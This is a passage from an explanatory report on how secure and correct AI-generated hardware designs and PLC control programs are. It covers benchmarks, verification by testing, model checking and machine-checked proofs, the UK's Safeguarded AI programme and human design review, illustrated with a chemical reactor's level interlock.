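The model with the highest functional score ranked third for security, so a team that chose a model by functional scores alone would not get the most secure one. Security also varied with the hardware description language. GPT-5.6-Luna passed the security tests for 42.7% of its designs in Verilog but only 24.1% in VHDL, where it also made more functional errors.

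These results come from first drafts written under unfavourable conditions, with extended reasoning switched off and no way for the models to test their code. SecRTL-Gen also has no human baseline. Engineers designed the reference circuits, but the researchers selected those circuits because they met both requirements, and the engineers could consult security documents that the models never received.

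### Naming the weakness

The models could often write the missing protection when the prompt identified the weakness. One variant of the experiment asked for a security analysis before the code, and another also gave the official name and description of the relevant weakness. For GPT-5.6-Luna, naming the weakness raised the security rate from 35.4% to 59.6% but cut the functional rate from 78.2% to 60.7%. The share of designs that passed both the security and functional checks rose from 31.5% to 52.2%.

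Those three rates are enough to work out the share of designs in each combination:

| GPT-5.6-Luna's designs | Functional specification only | Security analysis first | Weakness named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and pass the security tests | 31.5% | 46.9% | 52.2% |
| Work but fail the security tests | 46.7% | 20.2% | 8.5% |
| Pass the security tests but don't work | 3.9% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Fail both, or don't compile | 17.9% | 25.6% | 31.9% |

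The designs in the second row are the most dangerous, because an ordinary test programme would approve them. When the prompt gave only the functional specification, about 60% of the working designs were insecure. This fell to 14% when the prompt also named the weakness. More designs then failed outright, but functional tests reveal those failures, and an engineer can send the designs back for repair. On these figures, naming the weakness is clearly worthwhile, provided that someone reruns the functional tests.

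A protection could break a function. For instance, a circuit that clears its registers one step too early might erase the encrypted text before the next component reads it.

Naming the weakness also gives the models a lot of help, because each prompt identified the one weakness that the security tests would check. A real designer starts with a long catalogue of weaknesses and has to work out which ones apply. Asking for a security analysis is more realistic, and it still raised the five models' average security rate from 23.3% to 54.2%. Yang and colleagues did not test giving the models a list of countermeasures like OpenTitan's, which might be the cheapest remedy for a company that already keeps one.

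### Deriving the missing protections

Their remedy, RTL-Obliger, looks for the missing obligations in the specification. A language model first converts the text into a structured list of stored values, the operations on them and the circuit's operating stages. For the encryption circuit, the list would record that the key register holds a secret, that other transactions reuse the register, and that the circuit writes to it at the start.

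Ordinary code then compares this list with patterns that the researchers derived from the CWE catalogue. The pattern for leftover secrets requires a clearing operation for every reusable register that receives a secret. If $W$ is the set of such registers and $C$ the set that the specification clears on completion, the unprotected registers are

$$U=W\setminus C.$$

In the example, $W$ contains the key register and the plain-text register. If the specification clears only the key, $U$ contains the plain-text register, and the code issues an instruction to clear it when the work is done. That instruction is more useful than a general warning about CWE-226 because it identifies which register to clear and when.

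The language model next discards obligations that don't apply to the circuit. It writes a functional draft from the original specification and then edits the draft to meet the remaining obligations. Separating these steps is meant to preserve the circuit's function.

Across the five models, an average of 61.6% of designs passed both the functional and security tests, compared with 49.6% and 51.4% for two earlier methods that supply security knowledge to the model. For GPT-5.6-Luna, 66.1% of designs passed both, and the share passing the functional tests recovered to 80.6%. However, 14.5% of its designs worked but failed the security tests.

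Pattern matching made the largest difference. When the researchers had DeepSeek-v4-Pro propose the obligations itself and kept the other steps the same, its security rate fell from 69.8% to 59.4%. More testing was less effective. An existing agent that writes tests, runs them and repairs its code passed the functional tests for 71.9% of designs but the security tests for only 14.0%. Adding an agent that wrote security tests raised the security rate to 30.6% but used almost nine times as much text per design as RTL-Obliger.

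In nearly three-quarters of RTL-Obliger's remaining failures, at least some obligations had reached the last step, where the model had to apply them. In another 21%, the pattern matching missed the relevant weakness.

The 61.6% probably overstates how well the method would work on an ordinary project, because the researchers wrote patterns for the same five families that the benchmark tests. RTL-Obliger also has no patterns for the many protections on OpenTitan's own list that guard against deliberately induced faults or against side channels, through which a circuit's timing or power use leaks information.

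### Firmware and repeated attempts

Controllers also contain firmware, the low-level software that runs directly on the hardware. HardSecBench has 924 tasks covering 76 types of weakness in C firmware and Verilog circuits. The models again received only functional requirements. In the first version that compiled, the 18 models met 74% to 94% of the functional requirements but only 28% to 43% of the security requirements.

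Firmware was slightly less secure than circuits, with an average security rate of 38.3% compared with 44.9%. The models did worst on weaknesses involving power, clocks, temperature and resets, and on those involving memory. Many of these failures concerned timing, such as what a circuit does between two states. This matters for the reactor because someone has to decide whether `HighLimit` returns to 90% after a power cut or keeps its last value.

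HardSecBench is less realistic than SecRTL-Gen because language models wrote its tasks, reference answers and tests. Experts audited 100 of the tasks and found that they largely met the quality criteria. The models tested on HardSecBench date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer ones tested on SecRTL-Gen show the same gap between function and security.

Chen and colleagues also let the models repair functional errors using feedback. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 91.7% to 97.1% on function, but only from 37.5% to 42.9% on security. The feedback covered failed functional tests but not security, so little in it prompted the models to add protections. Similarly, if a control engineer keeps sending a program back because a valve closes late, the timing will improve but the program's limits will be no better protected.

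### The same omission at many sites

When Claude Opus 4.5 had five independent attempts, the share of security requirements that at least one attempt met rose only from 42.9% to 45.7%. If every attempt had had a separate 42.9% chance of meeting each requirement, the share would have been

$$1-(1-0.429)^5\approx 94\%.$$

The actual figure means the model nearly always included some protections and nearly always omitted others. GPT-5.1 was less consistent. Its figure rose from 45.8% to 53.9%, which is still far below what independent attempts would produce.

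When many plants use the same design tool, they can all end up with the same weakness. Suppose 200 reactors need a check on who may raise the level limit, and each of 200 engineers working separately has a 5% chance of forgetting it. About ten reactors will lack the check. If one tool writes all 200 programs and there is a 5% chance that it always omits the check, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 5% chance that all 200 lack it. Someone who discovers the omission at one plant could then look for it at the others.

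Shared libraries of function blocks can also spread one fault across many programs in human-led design. A vendor can correct a faulty library block once and notify everyone who uses it, whereas AI-generated copies of a fault may differ in their names and layout, and there may be no record of where they are. Correcting the AI tool at least protects every program it writes afterwards.

Field evidence for this pattern is weak. In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied the 1,000 most popular code repositories on GitHub and report that nearly identical insecure templates recur in unrelated projects. They attribute these to shared models, but they had to infer which code was AI-generated. Their detector was 72% accurate on a balanced test set, and its precision and recall imply that it mislabelled about 29% of human files as generated. At that rate, a collection with no AI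 code would appear to be about 29% AI-generated. They report AI-generated shares of 25% to 45%, depending on the programming language, so many of the files they call generated could be human work.

The same uncertainty affects the finding that people introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities in the sample. Even if the labels were right, judging who writes safer code would require knowing how much code people and AI each wrote.

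### Generated and human programs

A fairer test gives people and models the same tasks. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Illusion of Safety* with VulBench-CPP, a set of 8,918 C++ programs written for 851 programming-contest problems. Three AI models wrote 7,223 of the programs, and people wrote the rest. The researchers ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that detect forbidden operations as they happen, such as writing beyond the end of a block of memory.

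| Check | Generated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed runtime violation, all compiled programs | 9.3% | 2.6% |
| Confirmed runtime violation, programs with at least one test | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| Violation found by model checking, where it reached a verdict | 56.9% | 60.1% |
| Confirmed runtime violation, programs that passed every test | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The generated programs also failed more functional tests, which accounts for part of the gap in the first two rows. After adjusting for this and for differences between problems, Mahmud and colleagues found that the odds of a runtime violation were 2.15 times as high for generated code as for human code. Arithmetic overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage, was about eight times as common in generated code. Human programs more often read beyond the end of a list.

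Model checking gave the opposite result, with adjusted odds of 0.75 for generated code, but it was conclusive for only 40% of the programs. One reason for the disagreement is that the model checker considers every input, including those that the contest rules out. If a problem limits the input to numbers between 1 and 1,000, the checker may still report an overflow at minus two billion. Such a finding may be harmless in a contest, but an engineer should take it more seriously in a plant, where a broken transmitter or a hostile user may well send a value that the specification excludes.

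The last row of the table covers only programs that passed every test, which matters because engineers don't normally install programs that fail. Among these, the generated programs had fewer violations than the human-written ones. However, only 19% of the generated programs passed every test, compared with 75% of the human-written ones, and those that passed may mostly be solutions to easier problems. The counts are also small, with 14 violations against 27.

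The comparison favours people in another way, because the contest had accepted all the human programs, possibly after several failed submissions, while each generated program was a first attempt. The three models, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 Coder, were also fairly small, open and already old by 2026. The result therefore can't establish that today's best models write less secure C++ than engineers do.

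Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, made a much larger comparison. They collected 787,562 human functions from open-source projects and had three models write each function again from its description. A scanner then searched the code for insecure patterns. The table shows the share of functions with at least one finding:

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
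|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

People did best in Python and Java. In C, the closest of the three to controller firmware, the differences were small and human code had the most high-severity findings, with 13,565 compared with 5,941 for OpenAI's model and 11,491 for DeepSeek-Coder. The human code contained more buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than the reserved memory can hold. The code from those two models contained more race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first.

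Generated functions were generally about half as long as human ones, so they had less room for flaws and may also have done less. Qwen's C results look better than they are because 16% of its functions were empty or malformed, and the scanner can't find patterns in such code. A scanner also flags suspicious code without confirming that it causes harm. In VulBench-CPP, one such tool flagged human and generated programs at similar rates, although their runtime violations differed greatly.

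Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks. About a third of its answers had security findings. This isn't a typical rate, because the researchers chose tasks for which earlier code was especially prone to problems, but it shows that the problem persists in stronger models.

Whether people or models wrote more secure code in these studies depended on the language, the model and the method of checking, so the results don't support a general claim for either. None of the programs controlled a plant, so the studies are more useful for deciding which flaws to look for than for predicting how many a generated PLC program will contain.

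### Parts for the wrong controller

A generated program can also use components that don't suit the equipment. PLC vendors' dialects differ in their function blocks and in details such as how a counter resets. *AutoPLC* gives the example of a simple queue, which an engineer can write with pointers (direct references to places in memory) on Beckhoff controllers but must write differently on other platforms.

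The compiler catches many of these mismatches, but not all. Kersting and colleagues explain that some Mitsubishi Electric instructions come in two versions whose names differ by a final P. The version with the P runs once, when its condition becomes true, whereas the other can run in every scan while the condition holds. If the condition lasts ten seconds and a scan takes half a second, the program may perform an action 20 times instead of once. Both versions are valid, so the compiler wouldn't flag the use of the wrong one.

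The same problem affects software that communicates with a controller from outside. In *Real Package, Wrong Controller*, Rashid, Hira and Rath (2026) checked whether 883 generated scripts, from a collection made for research on attacks, used communication libraries whose documentation covers the intended vendor's controllers. In 20.4% of the scripts, at least one library didn't match. The rate was 14.2% when they counted only scripts that had one clear target vendor and used the unsuitable library for communication.

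Checking that a library exists is little help. In a smaller sample, 28 of 29 scripts with a mismatch or a similar fault passed this check because the libraries were real but belonged to another vendor.

The rates are uncertain because Rashid and colleagues took the target vendor from the names of the files. For scripts that also named a vendor in their code, the mismatch rate was 23.9% when the target was taken from the file name and 11.6% when it was taken from the code. None of the 28 human files with a known target had a mismatch, but 28 files are too few for a comparison. Most of the human files in the collection were also source code or tests for the libraries themselves.

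A script that uses an unsuitable library usually doesn't work, which is a functional fault. The fault can become a security weakness when someone works around it, for example by adding a protocol converter that gives more people a route to the controller. A list of approved components for each controller would prevent most such mistakes, and scripts are easy to check against it automatically.

### Confidential data in the prompt

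A tool can also weaken security before it writes anything. To generate the reactor's diagram, a model needs the narrative, which lists the devices, limits and interlocks. The same text would help someone interfere with the plant. If the model runs on an outside company's servers, the plant's security depends partly on how that company stores the text and who can read it.

Manufacturers also treat control logic as a trade secret, and some operators of critical infrastructure prohibit cloud-based tools. Kersting and colleagues cite an industry survey on AI tools that retrieve company documents, in which respondents rated the importance of data protection 8.9 out of 10, slightly above that of the quality of the results.

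Their alternative is the small model described earlier, which can run on an ordinary engineering laptop. However, the system was not completely offline in the test where 86% of the model's programs compiled, because it needed a hosted OpenAI model to find the relevant passages in the manuals. Without those passages, 73% compiled. Training on Mitsubishi Electric's dialect was essential, since only 25% of programs compiled when the same small model lacked that training, even with the passages.

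A local model keeps the control narrative inside the plant, but it may write less coherent logic than an outside model. Engineers who use an outside model can remove the site's name and replace labels such as LT-104, but they have to include the limits and interlocks because the model needs them to write the program.

### Finding and repairing flaws

AI can also help to secure designs, including those that people wrote. In *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs*, Santana, Gyaase and Zheng (2026) gave Microsoft Copilot 32 small circuit designs, 27 with a known type of weakness and five with none. They guided Copilot through a fixed sequence in which it identified the type of circuit and what needed protection, traced how data moved through the circuit, and then worked through checklists for the relevant weaknesses. Copilot wrote tests for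 the flaws it suspected and, if a test failed, had up to three attempts to repair the design.

Of the 32 designs, 27 passed, including 24 of the 27 that had a weakness. Copilot was good at explaining what a circuit did and which parts mattered for security, and it often recognised the flaw before reaching the checklists. This is a useful start for an engineer with hundreds of circuit blocks to review.

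The pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because Copilot wrote the tests that the circuits had to pass. Santana and colleagues found that Copilot was weakest at writing tests. Some tests didn't check the intended protection, and others failed to reset the circuit between cases, so one result affected the next.

Copilot also reported at least one flaw in each of the five designs without a weakness. Five is a small sample, but a tool that flags every design doesn't help an engineer decide which to examine first. In many of the false alarms, Copilot recommended locks or access controls that the circuits didn't need. It received no description of the circuits' purpose, so it had no good way to judge whether a missing protection was necessary.

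The same lack of context affected the repairs, some of which changed what the circuit was supposed to do. Copilot sometimes added an input for the user's privilege level to a circuit that did not need one. A similar repair to the reactor's program might require an engineer's authorisation for every command to the acid valve. This would stop an intruder from opening the valve, but it could also stop an operator from closing it in an emergency. Engineers therefore need to repeat the functional and safety tests after a security repair, and whoever writes the repair needs to know which actions must always remain available.

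## What automatic checks can and cannot establish

An engineer can run five kinds of automatic check on a generated program for the reactor. The checks differ in the inputs they need and in what a pass means.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | The program and one vendor's compiler | The program follows that dialect's grammar and type rules | Whether it controls the plant correctly |
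| Testing | The program, chosen inputs and expected outputs | The outputs matched on those inputs, in the scans compared | All other inputs, and mistakes in the expected outputs |
| Closed-loop simulation | The program, a simulated plant and chosen scenarios | The simulated plant behaved well in those scenarios | Other scenarios, and differences from the real plant |
| Model checking | The program, a property and the range of possible inputs | No sequence of those inputs violates the property, at least up to the number of scans searched | Whether the property and the input range are right |
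| Mathematical proof | A model of the program or plant, assumptions and a theorem | The theorem follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold at the plant, and whether it is the right theorem |

### Comparing every scan

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen and colleagues measured how much the first check misses. Their benchmark CycleBench, from October 2026, has 301 tasks in Structured Text, each with a written specification, a hidden reference program and at least one sequence of inputs. Most of the reference programs came from public code collections, and two PLC engineers checked the specifications against them. Test software runs each generated program alongside the reference, compares every output after every scan, and fails the program if any output differs.

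Eight models wrote programs directly and inside adapted versions of Agents4PLC, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 outcomes, 84.0% compiled and 72.1% behaved correctly. LLM4PLC compiled most often, but Agents4PLC produced more programs that behaved correctly, so it would have been a mistake to choose a method by its compilation rate. When models wrote programs directly, the gap between the compilation and correctness rates grew from about 4 percentage points for tasks whose reference solution had up to 20 lines to about 24 points for those with more than 80. The reactor's level rule is a short program, but its start-up sequence is probably longer.

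GPT-5.5 was the strongest model in the test, though better ones have appeared since. Of the programs it wrote directly, almost 97% compiled and 84% were correct, a gap no smaller than average.

Whether a test catches a fault also depends on which scans it compares. One CycleBench task is a shift register, which holds four bits, Q0 to Q3. At each shift, every bit moves one place along and a new value, D0, enters at Q0. On a bottling line, such a register could track which of four positions hold a bottle. GPT-4o wrote logic equivalent to this:

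```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

When the second line runs, Q0 already holds the new value, so that value spreads to all four places in a single scan. The reference program assigns Q3 first and Q0 last, so it copies the old bits before overwriting them.

| Scan | Action | Reference | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all bits | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
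| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset | 0000 | 0000 |

For two scans, the program records four positions as empty, although three of them hold bottles. The reset then hides the mistake, so the program passes a test that compares only the final outputs.

Chen and colleagues found that this is common. They took 157 behavioural failures in programs that five of the models had written directly, and compared outputs at fewer scans. Checking every second scan missed 11 of the failures, checking every fifth missed 34, and checking only the last missed 98. Depending on where the counting started, checking every fifth scan missed between 19 and 44. A brief wrong output can matter a great deal if another part of the plant reacts to it, for example by starting a motor that then keeps running.

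Comparing every scan can't reveal errors on untested inputs, and the median CycleBench task has only 15 scans. The test software also uses the same compiler for the generated program and the reference, so a compiler fault could affect both in the same way and go unnoticed.

### Tests written by the same model

Somebody has to work out the expected outputs for the tests. CycleGen, a method from the same study, has a model do this by writing up to six test cases from the specification. The model then writes five programs in separate sessions, without seeing the tests, and gets one chance to repair each program that the compiler rejects. CycleGen returns the program that does best on the tests.

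| Method | Correct | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 74.6% | 1,929 |
| Five programs, first one that compiles | 79.9% | 9,740 |
| The same, with repairs | 81.7% | 11,922 |
| The same, with the tests choosing | 83.3% | 18,197 |

The whole method gained 8.7 points, but more than half of that came from having five attempts. The tests themselves added 1.6 points, turning 49 failures into successes and ten successes into failures. Of the 402 tasks that still failed, counting a task once for each model that failed it, 327 had no correct program among the five, so even perfect tests could not have selected one.

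The tests were often wrong too. Chen and colleagues ran 138 of the generated test suites on the reference programs, and only 75 accepted the reference in every scored case. Such tests are slightly helpful for ranking candidates, but as a gate that every program must pass, they would reject a correct program nearly half the time. With GPT-4o, a rebuilt version of SemaPLC, which does have a gate, accepted 75 programs, six of them wrong, and rejected 42 correct ones.

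A false alarm wastes time. A common-mode error, in which the program and its test share the same mistake, is worse because the faulty program passes the test. Writing the tests first, as CycleGen does, prevents the model from copying an error from its code into the tests. But the model can still misread the specification the same way when it writes the tests and the code, as with the sensor PLCWorld describes.

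Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 5% of generated programs are wrong and the tests miss 10% of unrelated mistakes. Then 0.5% of programs are wrong and pass. But if three in five of the mistakes are misreadings that the tests repeat, the share becomes

$$0.05\times(0.6\times1+0.4\times0.1)=3.2\%,$$

which is more than six times as high, although the tests are just as good at finding other mistakes.

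### Mistakes that separate authors share

The obvious remedy is to use a second author. Knight and Leveson tested how well this works with human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, all from one specification. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million inputs.

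Each program was right on at least 99% of the inputs, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on roughly 130 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The programmers had not copied from each other, but they found some of the same cases difficult. On most of the failing inputs only one program was wrong, so a second version was still useful, though much less useful than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

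Language models have even more in common than students do, since they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, which is worrying for anyone who plans to use one company's model to check another's.

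However, multiple-choice questions are very different from control programs. Also, when the answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly appear to share an error. The study supports treating a second model as a partly independent check, but it doesn't measure how much the models' errors overlap on PLC code.

Chang and Khan validated the software that replays recovered programs by comparing it with two open-source tools, reasoning that separately written programs were unlikely to contain the same error. The comparison exposed five defects in how their software interpreted the language and another in how it handled number widths. In the final round, their software and one of the tools agreed on every scan in 135 of 144 runs. The other nine differed only because one program converted times to seconds and the other to milliseconds, a choice the standard leaves to the vendor. Disagreement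 reliably shows that something needs attention, but agreement is weaker evidence because both programs could misread the standard in the same place.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a program passes every test. If it fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent, it passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

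$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. In the earlier table of level protections for the reactor, two separate switches failed once in 1,000 demands. It takes 3,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that a program is as reliable. If the level reaches the limit once every ten years, that many trials would take 30,000 years of operation.

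A simulator could run 3,000 fillings overnight, but the formula requires trials that are independent and representative of real use. If the program receives exactly the same readings each time, 3,000 fillings amount to one trial. The engineer has to vary the feed rate, the starting level, the transmitter faults and the valve's closing time in roughly the proportions that will occur in the real plant. Nobody knows those proportions well, especially for rare combinations, which are the most likely to make the program fail. The bound also applies only to the simulated reactor, and a search can exploit a simulator's errors, as happened with the overlapping solar panels.

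One failure in $n$ trials raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, which makes the requirement harder to meet. If the engineer then repairs the program, it is a new program, and strictly speaking the count of trials starts again.

A benchmark score can put an upper limit on how often a tool fails across many different tasks. For a perfect score on CycleBench's 301 tasks, that limit would be about 1% on similar tasks. At that rate, about two of a plant's 200 generated programs would be faulty, and the score wouldn't identify them. The best result so far is 87.7%, from GLM-5.2 inside CycleGen. Benchmarks are useful for choosing between tools, but even a perfect score on one this size could not show that a tool is reliable enough to protect a reactor.

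### The level rule as a formal property

Model checking and proof don't sample. They can cover every value of the level at once, provided that someone writes the rule as a formula:

$$\Box\big((L\le20\;\lor\;L\ge90)\Rightarrow\neg\,\text{AcidValve}\big).$$

The box means "after every scan", and $L$ is the level that LT-104 reports. In the original four-line program, if $L$ is at least 90, `HighAlarm` is true, so `Permit` is false, and therefore `AcidValve` is false. The proof for the low side works the same way.

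Model checking is just as good at finding mistakes. If the program combines the alarms with AND instead of OR, a model checker can return a counterexample such as $L=95$ with the valve open. If the `Permit` line comes before the alarms, the counterexample needs two scans, one at 89.9% and one at 90.0%. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applies model checking to ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language that resembles relay wiring.

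A program that never admits acid also satisfies the formula. The engineer therefore needs a second property, which states that acid does flow on request between the limits:

$$\Box\big((20<L<90\;\land\;\text{AcidRequest})\Rightarrow\text{AcidValve}\big).$$

The version with the three-second timer violates this property whenever it waits to reopen the valve. The delay isn't a fault, so the engineer would have to rewrite the property to allow for it.

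There is a subtler gap. Some controllers store an invalid reading as a special value called NaN, "not a number". In standard floating-point arithmetic, NaN is neither at most 20 nor at least 90. Neither alarm comes on, and the program permits acid. The first formula doesn't forbid this, because its condition is false as well. Turning the formula round fixes it:

$$\Box\big(\text{AcidValve}\Rightarrow(20<L\;\land\;L<90)\big).$$

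The two versions are equivalent for ordinary numbers. With NaN, the second one fails and exposes the problem, but only if the checker models the controller's arithmetic. A proof that treats $L$ as a real number would miss it.

All these properties concern the reported level and the command to the valve. What the plant's owner wants is a statement about the true level $H$ and the actual acid flow $q$:

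$$\Box\,(H\ge90\Rightarrow q=0).$$

This doesn't follow from the program alone. To connect the two, the engineer has to assume that the sensor is truthful and that the valve closes. Suppose LT-104 is accurate to within 1%, acid stops within 12 seconds of a 90% reading, and the level rises by at most 0.2% a second. The true level can then be 91% when LT-104 reports 90%, and acid may keep flowing until it reaches

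$$90+1+12\times0.2=93.4\%.$$

Even if every assumption holds, the statement about 90% is false. To make it true, the engineer has to lower the limit in the program to 86.6%.

If LT-104 sticks at 50% or the valve jams open, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer describes the reactor. More proving would not help, but a separate level switch would. Software can also check the proof's assumptions while the plant runs, for instance by raising an alarm if acid is flowing in but the reported level doesn't change. Baras and colleagues combine such monitoring with formal proof and simulation in their work on robots, since each covers a weakness in the others. Formal models lose accuracy as they simplify the system, simulation can't guarantee the absence of faults, and a monitor can only react to a problem once the system is running.

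### AI-written proofs for controllers

Proofs used to be too laborious for most control projects. Language models can now write many of them, and engineers don't have to trust the model, because a separate program can check the proof. In Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) uses AI to search for proofs, accepted by the kernel, that a postcondition holds after a program runs if its inputs satisfy a precondition. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026) provides an open library of definitions and theorems for dynamical systems, so that each project doesn't have to write its own.

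Proofs about a whole plant often use a barrier certificate. This is a formula whose value is at least zero wherever the system may start, below zero in every unsafe state, and unable to cross from one to the other. For the reactor with a perfect transmitter, let $r$ be the number of seconds for which feed could still flow. It is 12 while the level is below 90% and counts down to zero from the moment the level reaches 90%. Then

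$$B=92.4-L-0.2\,r$$

is a barrier certificate for the claim that the level never exceeds 92.4%. Below 90%, $B$ equals $90-L$, which is positive. From 90% upwards, $L$ rises by at most 0.2 a second while $0.2\,r$ falls by 0.2, so $B$ can't decrease. When $r$ reaches zero, the feed has stopped. Above 92.4%, $B$ would have to be negative, so the reactor can't get there. Anyone can check this in a minute, although finding such a formula for a system with many variables is hard. The argument also assumes that closing the acid valve stops all inflow. If ammonia keeps coming, the level keeps rising.

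*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to search for certificates. For each system, the model proposes a formula, and a control law if there is a controller to design. Ordinary code turns the proposal into a list of inequalities to prove and tests them at sample points, which eliminates many bad proposals with little computation. Automatic solvers then look for counterexamples. If a solver runs out of time or can't give a definite answer, an AI agent attempts a proof in Lean. The agent may write only the proof, not change the statement, and an audit rejects placeholders and extra axioms. Failures go back to the model, which can propose up to five candidates.

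One example has two variables and a cosine in its equations. The model proposed $W=1-x_1^2-x_2^2$ as the certificate, along with a control law. The solvers settled three of the four inequalities in their allotted time. The fourth contains the cosine and requires the system to always move inwards at the edge of the safe circle. It was passed to Lean, where the first two proofs failed because of a missing lemma name and a mismatched argument, and the third succeeded.

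LLM2Cert verified 81 of 105 systems, or 63 if only its first proposal counted. At least one of five older methods could handle 51 of the systems, and together those methods verified 19 of the 51 under their own conditions. Only 11 of those results held when Cao and colleagues removed simplifications, such as ignoring a small region around the equilibrium. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 under the stricter conditions. The Lean agent repaired 21 of 26 failed proofs when it received detailed error messages, but only one when it learned only that a proof had failed.

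These are strong results, and they cover both controllers that a model designed and ones it was given. The failure to find proofs for 24 systems doesn't show whether they are safe. In the successful cases, only a solver, not Lean's kernel, has checked 253 of the 296 inequalities, so those results also depend on the solver being free of bugs. Cao and colleagues did not compare the method with the work of control engineers.

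A certificate proves a property of equations. In the proof, the control law receives the system's exact state, whereas a real controller relies on readings from transmitters that might stick. The proof also doesn't cover the PLC program, so an engineer who turns the control law into Structured Text has to show separately that the program implements it, with rounding and a scan every half second.

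### Safeguarded AI

The largest public effort to close these gaps is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. It began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was for AI to control real systems such as energy networks with mathematical safety guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system's output through only with a proof that the output is safe under an explicit model of the world.

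The programme has since moved away from physical plants. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced that general-purpose AI had advanced so quickly that it was no longer worth building specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, confirms that £18 million moved from machine learning to open-source tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also cancelled the second round of funding for cyber-physical applications but let first-round projects finish. In mid-2026, ARIA explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that this work had been meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI, which depended on dangerous models not becoming openly available. ARIA no longer considered that condition realistic and prioritised cybersecurity instead.

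Ammann cites a precedent for that choice. In DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs took a great deal of labour, which AI might now reduce.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is still recruiting as of early December 2026. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, teams can apply at any time to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles, while a separate team attacks the results. Awards are £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, and the latest cut-off was 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice. ARIA has not announced the next date or the winners of its earlier call. Some theory projects have closed, but others are listed as active on ARIA's *Funded projects* page, including Alessandro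 Abate's project on formal certification of AI agents. Abate is also a senior author of LLM2Cert.

The programme has therefore produced theory and tools that may help with controllers, but its main demonstrations will now be in software security. Ammann still lists industrial process control and water treatment as possible later uses. She also writes in her plan that, as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For the reactor, someone still has to notice that a proof about LT-104's reading doesn't establish the actual level in the tank.

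## What human reviewers catch and miss

In a design review, people who did not produce a design examine it before the project moves on. Their job includes noticing what a proof leaves out.

### What a reviewer needs

*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a demanding form of review. Competitors receive a chip's RTL code, its specification and a threat model, which states who might attack the chip and how. Whether a person, a scanner or a language model finds a suspected flaw, the team must reproduce it with a test or a formal trace before reporting what triggers it, what harm it does and how to fix it.

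A reviewer of the reactor's level interlock needs the control narrative, the piping diagram, the hazard analysis and the test records as well as the generated diagram. With the generated diagram alone, the reviewer can judge only whether it looks like other diagrams. The reviewer should also have information that the tool lacked, for example that maintenance staff sometimes open a hand-operated bypass around the acid valve.

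The reviewer then traces each choice in the diagram back to a requirement, and each requirement forward to the diagram:

| Starting point | What the reviewer finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| OR function between the alarms | It implements "above 20% and below 90%" | Accept |
| Three-second delay before reopening | Nothing in the narrative asks for it | Accept if the process engineer adds it to the narrative |
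| High alarm at 90% | It matches the narrative, but sensor error and valve delay call for 86.6% | Return the narrative for correction |
| "Acid must stop even if LT-104 has failed" | Nothing in the diagram does this | Reject |

Only the forward trace exposes a missing safeguard, because there is nothing in the diagram for the reviewer to question. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject the design. Otherwise, the controller can ship with their objections unresolved.

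### Reviewing early or late

A company can review the finished artefact, require approval at each stage, or focus on controlling the specification. If reviewers see only the finished diagram, they may not discover that the reactor needs a second level switch until the contractor has built the control cabinet. If their approval were required at the architecture stage, they would catch this before anyone generated a program.

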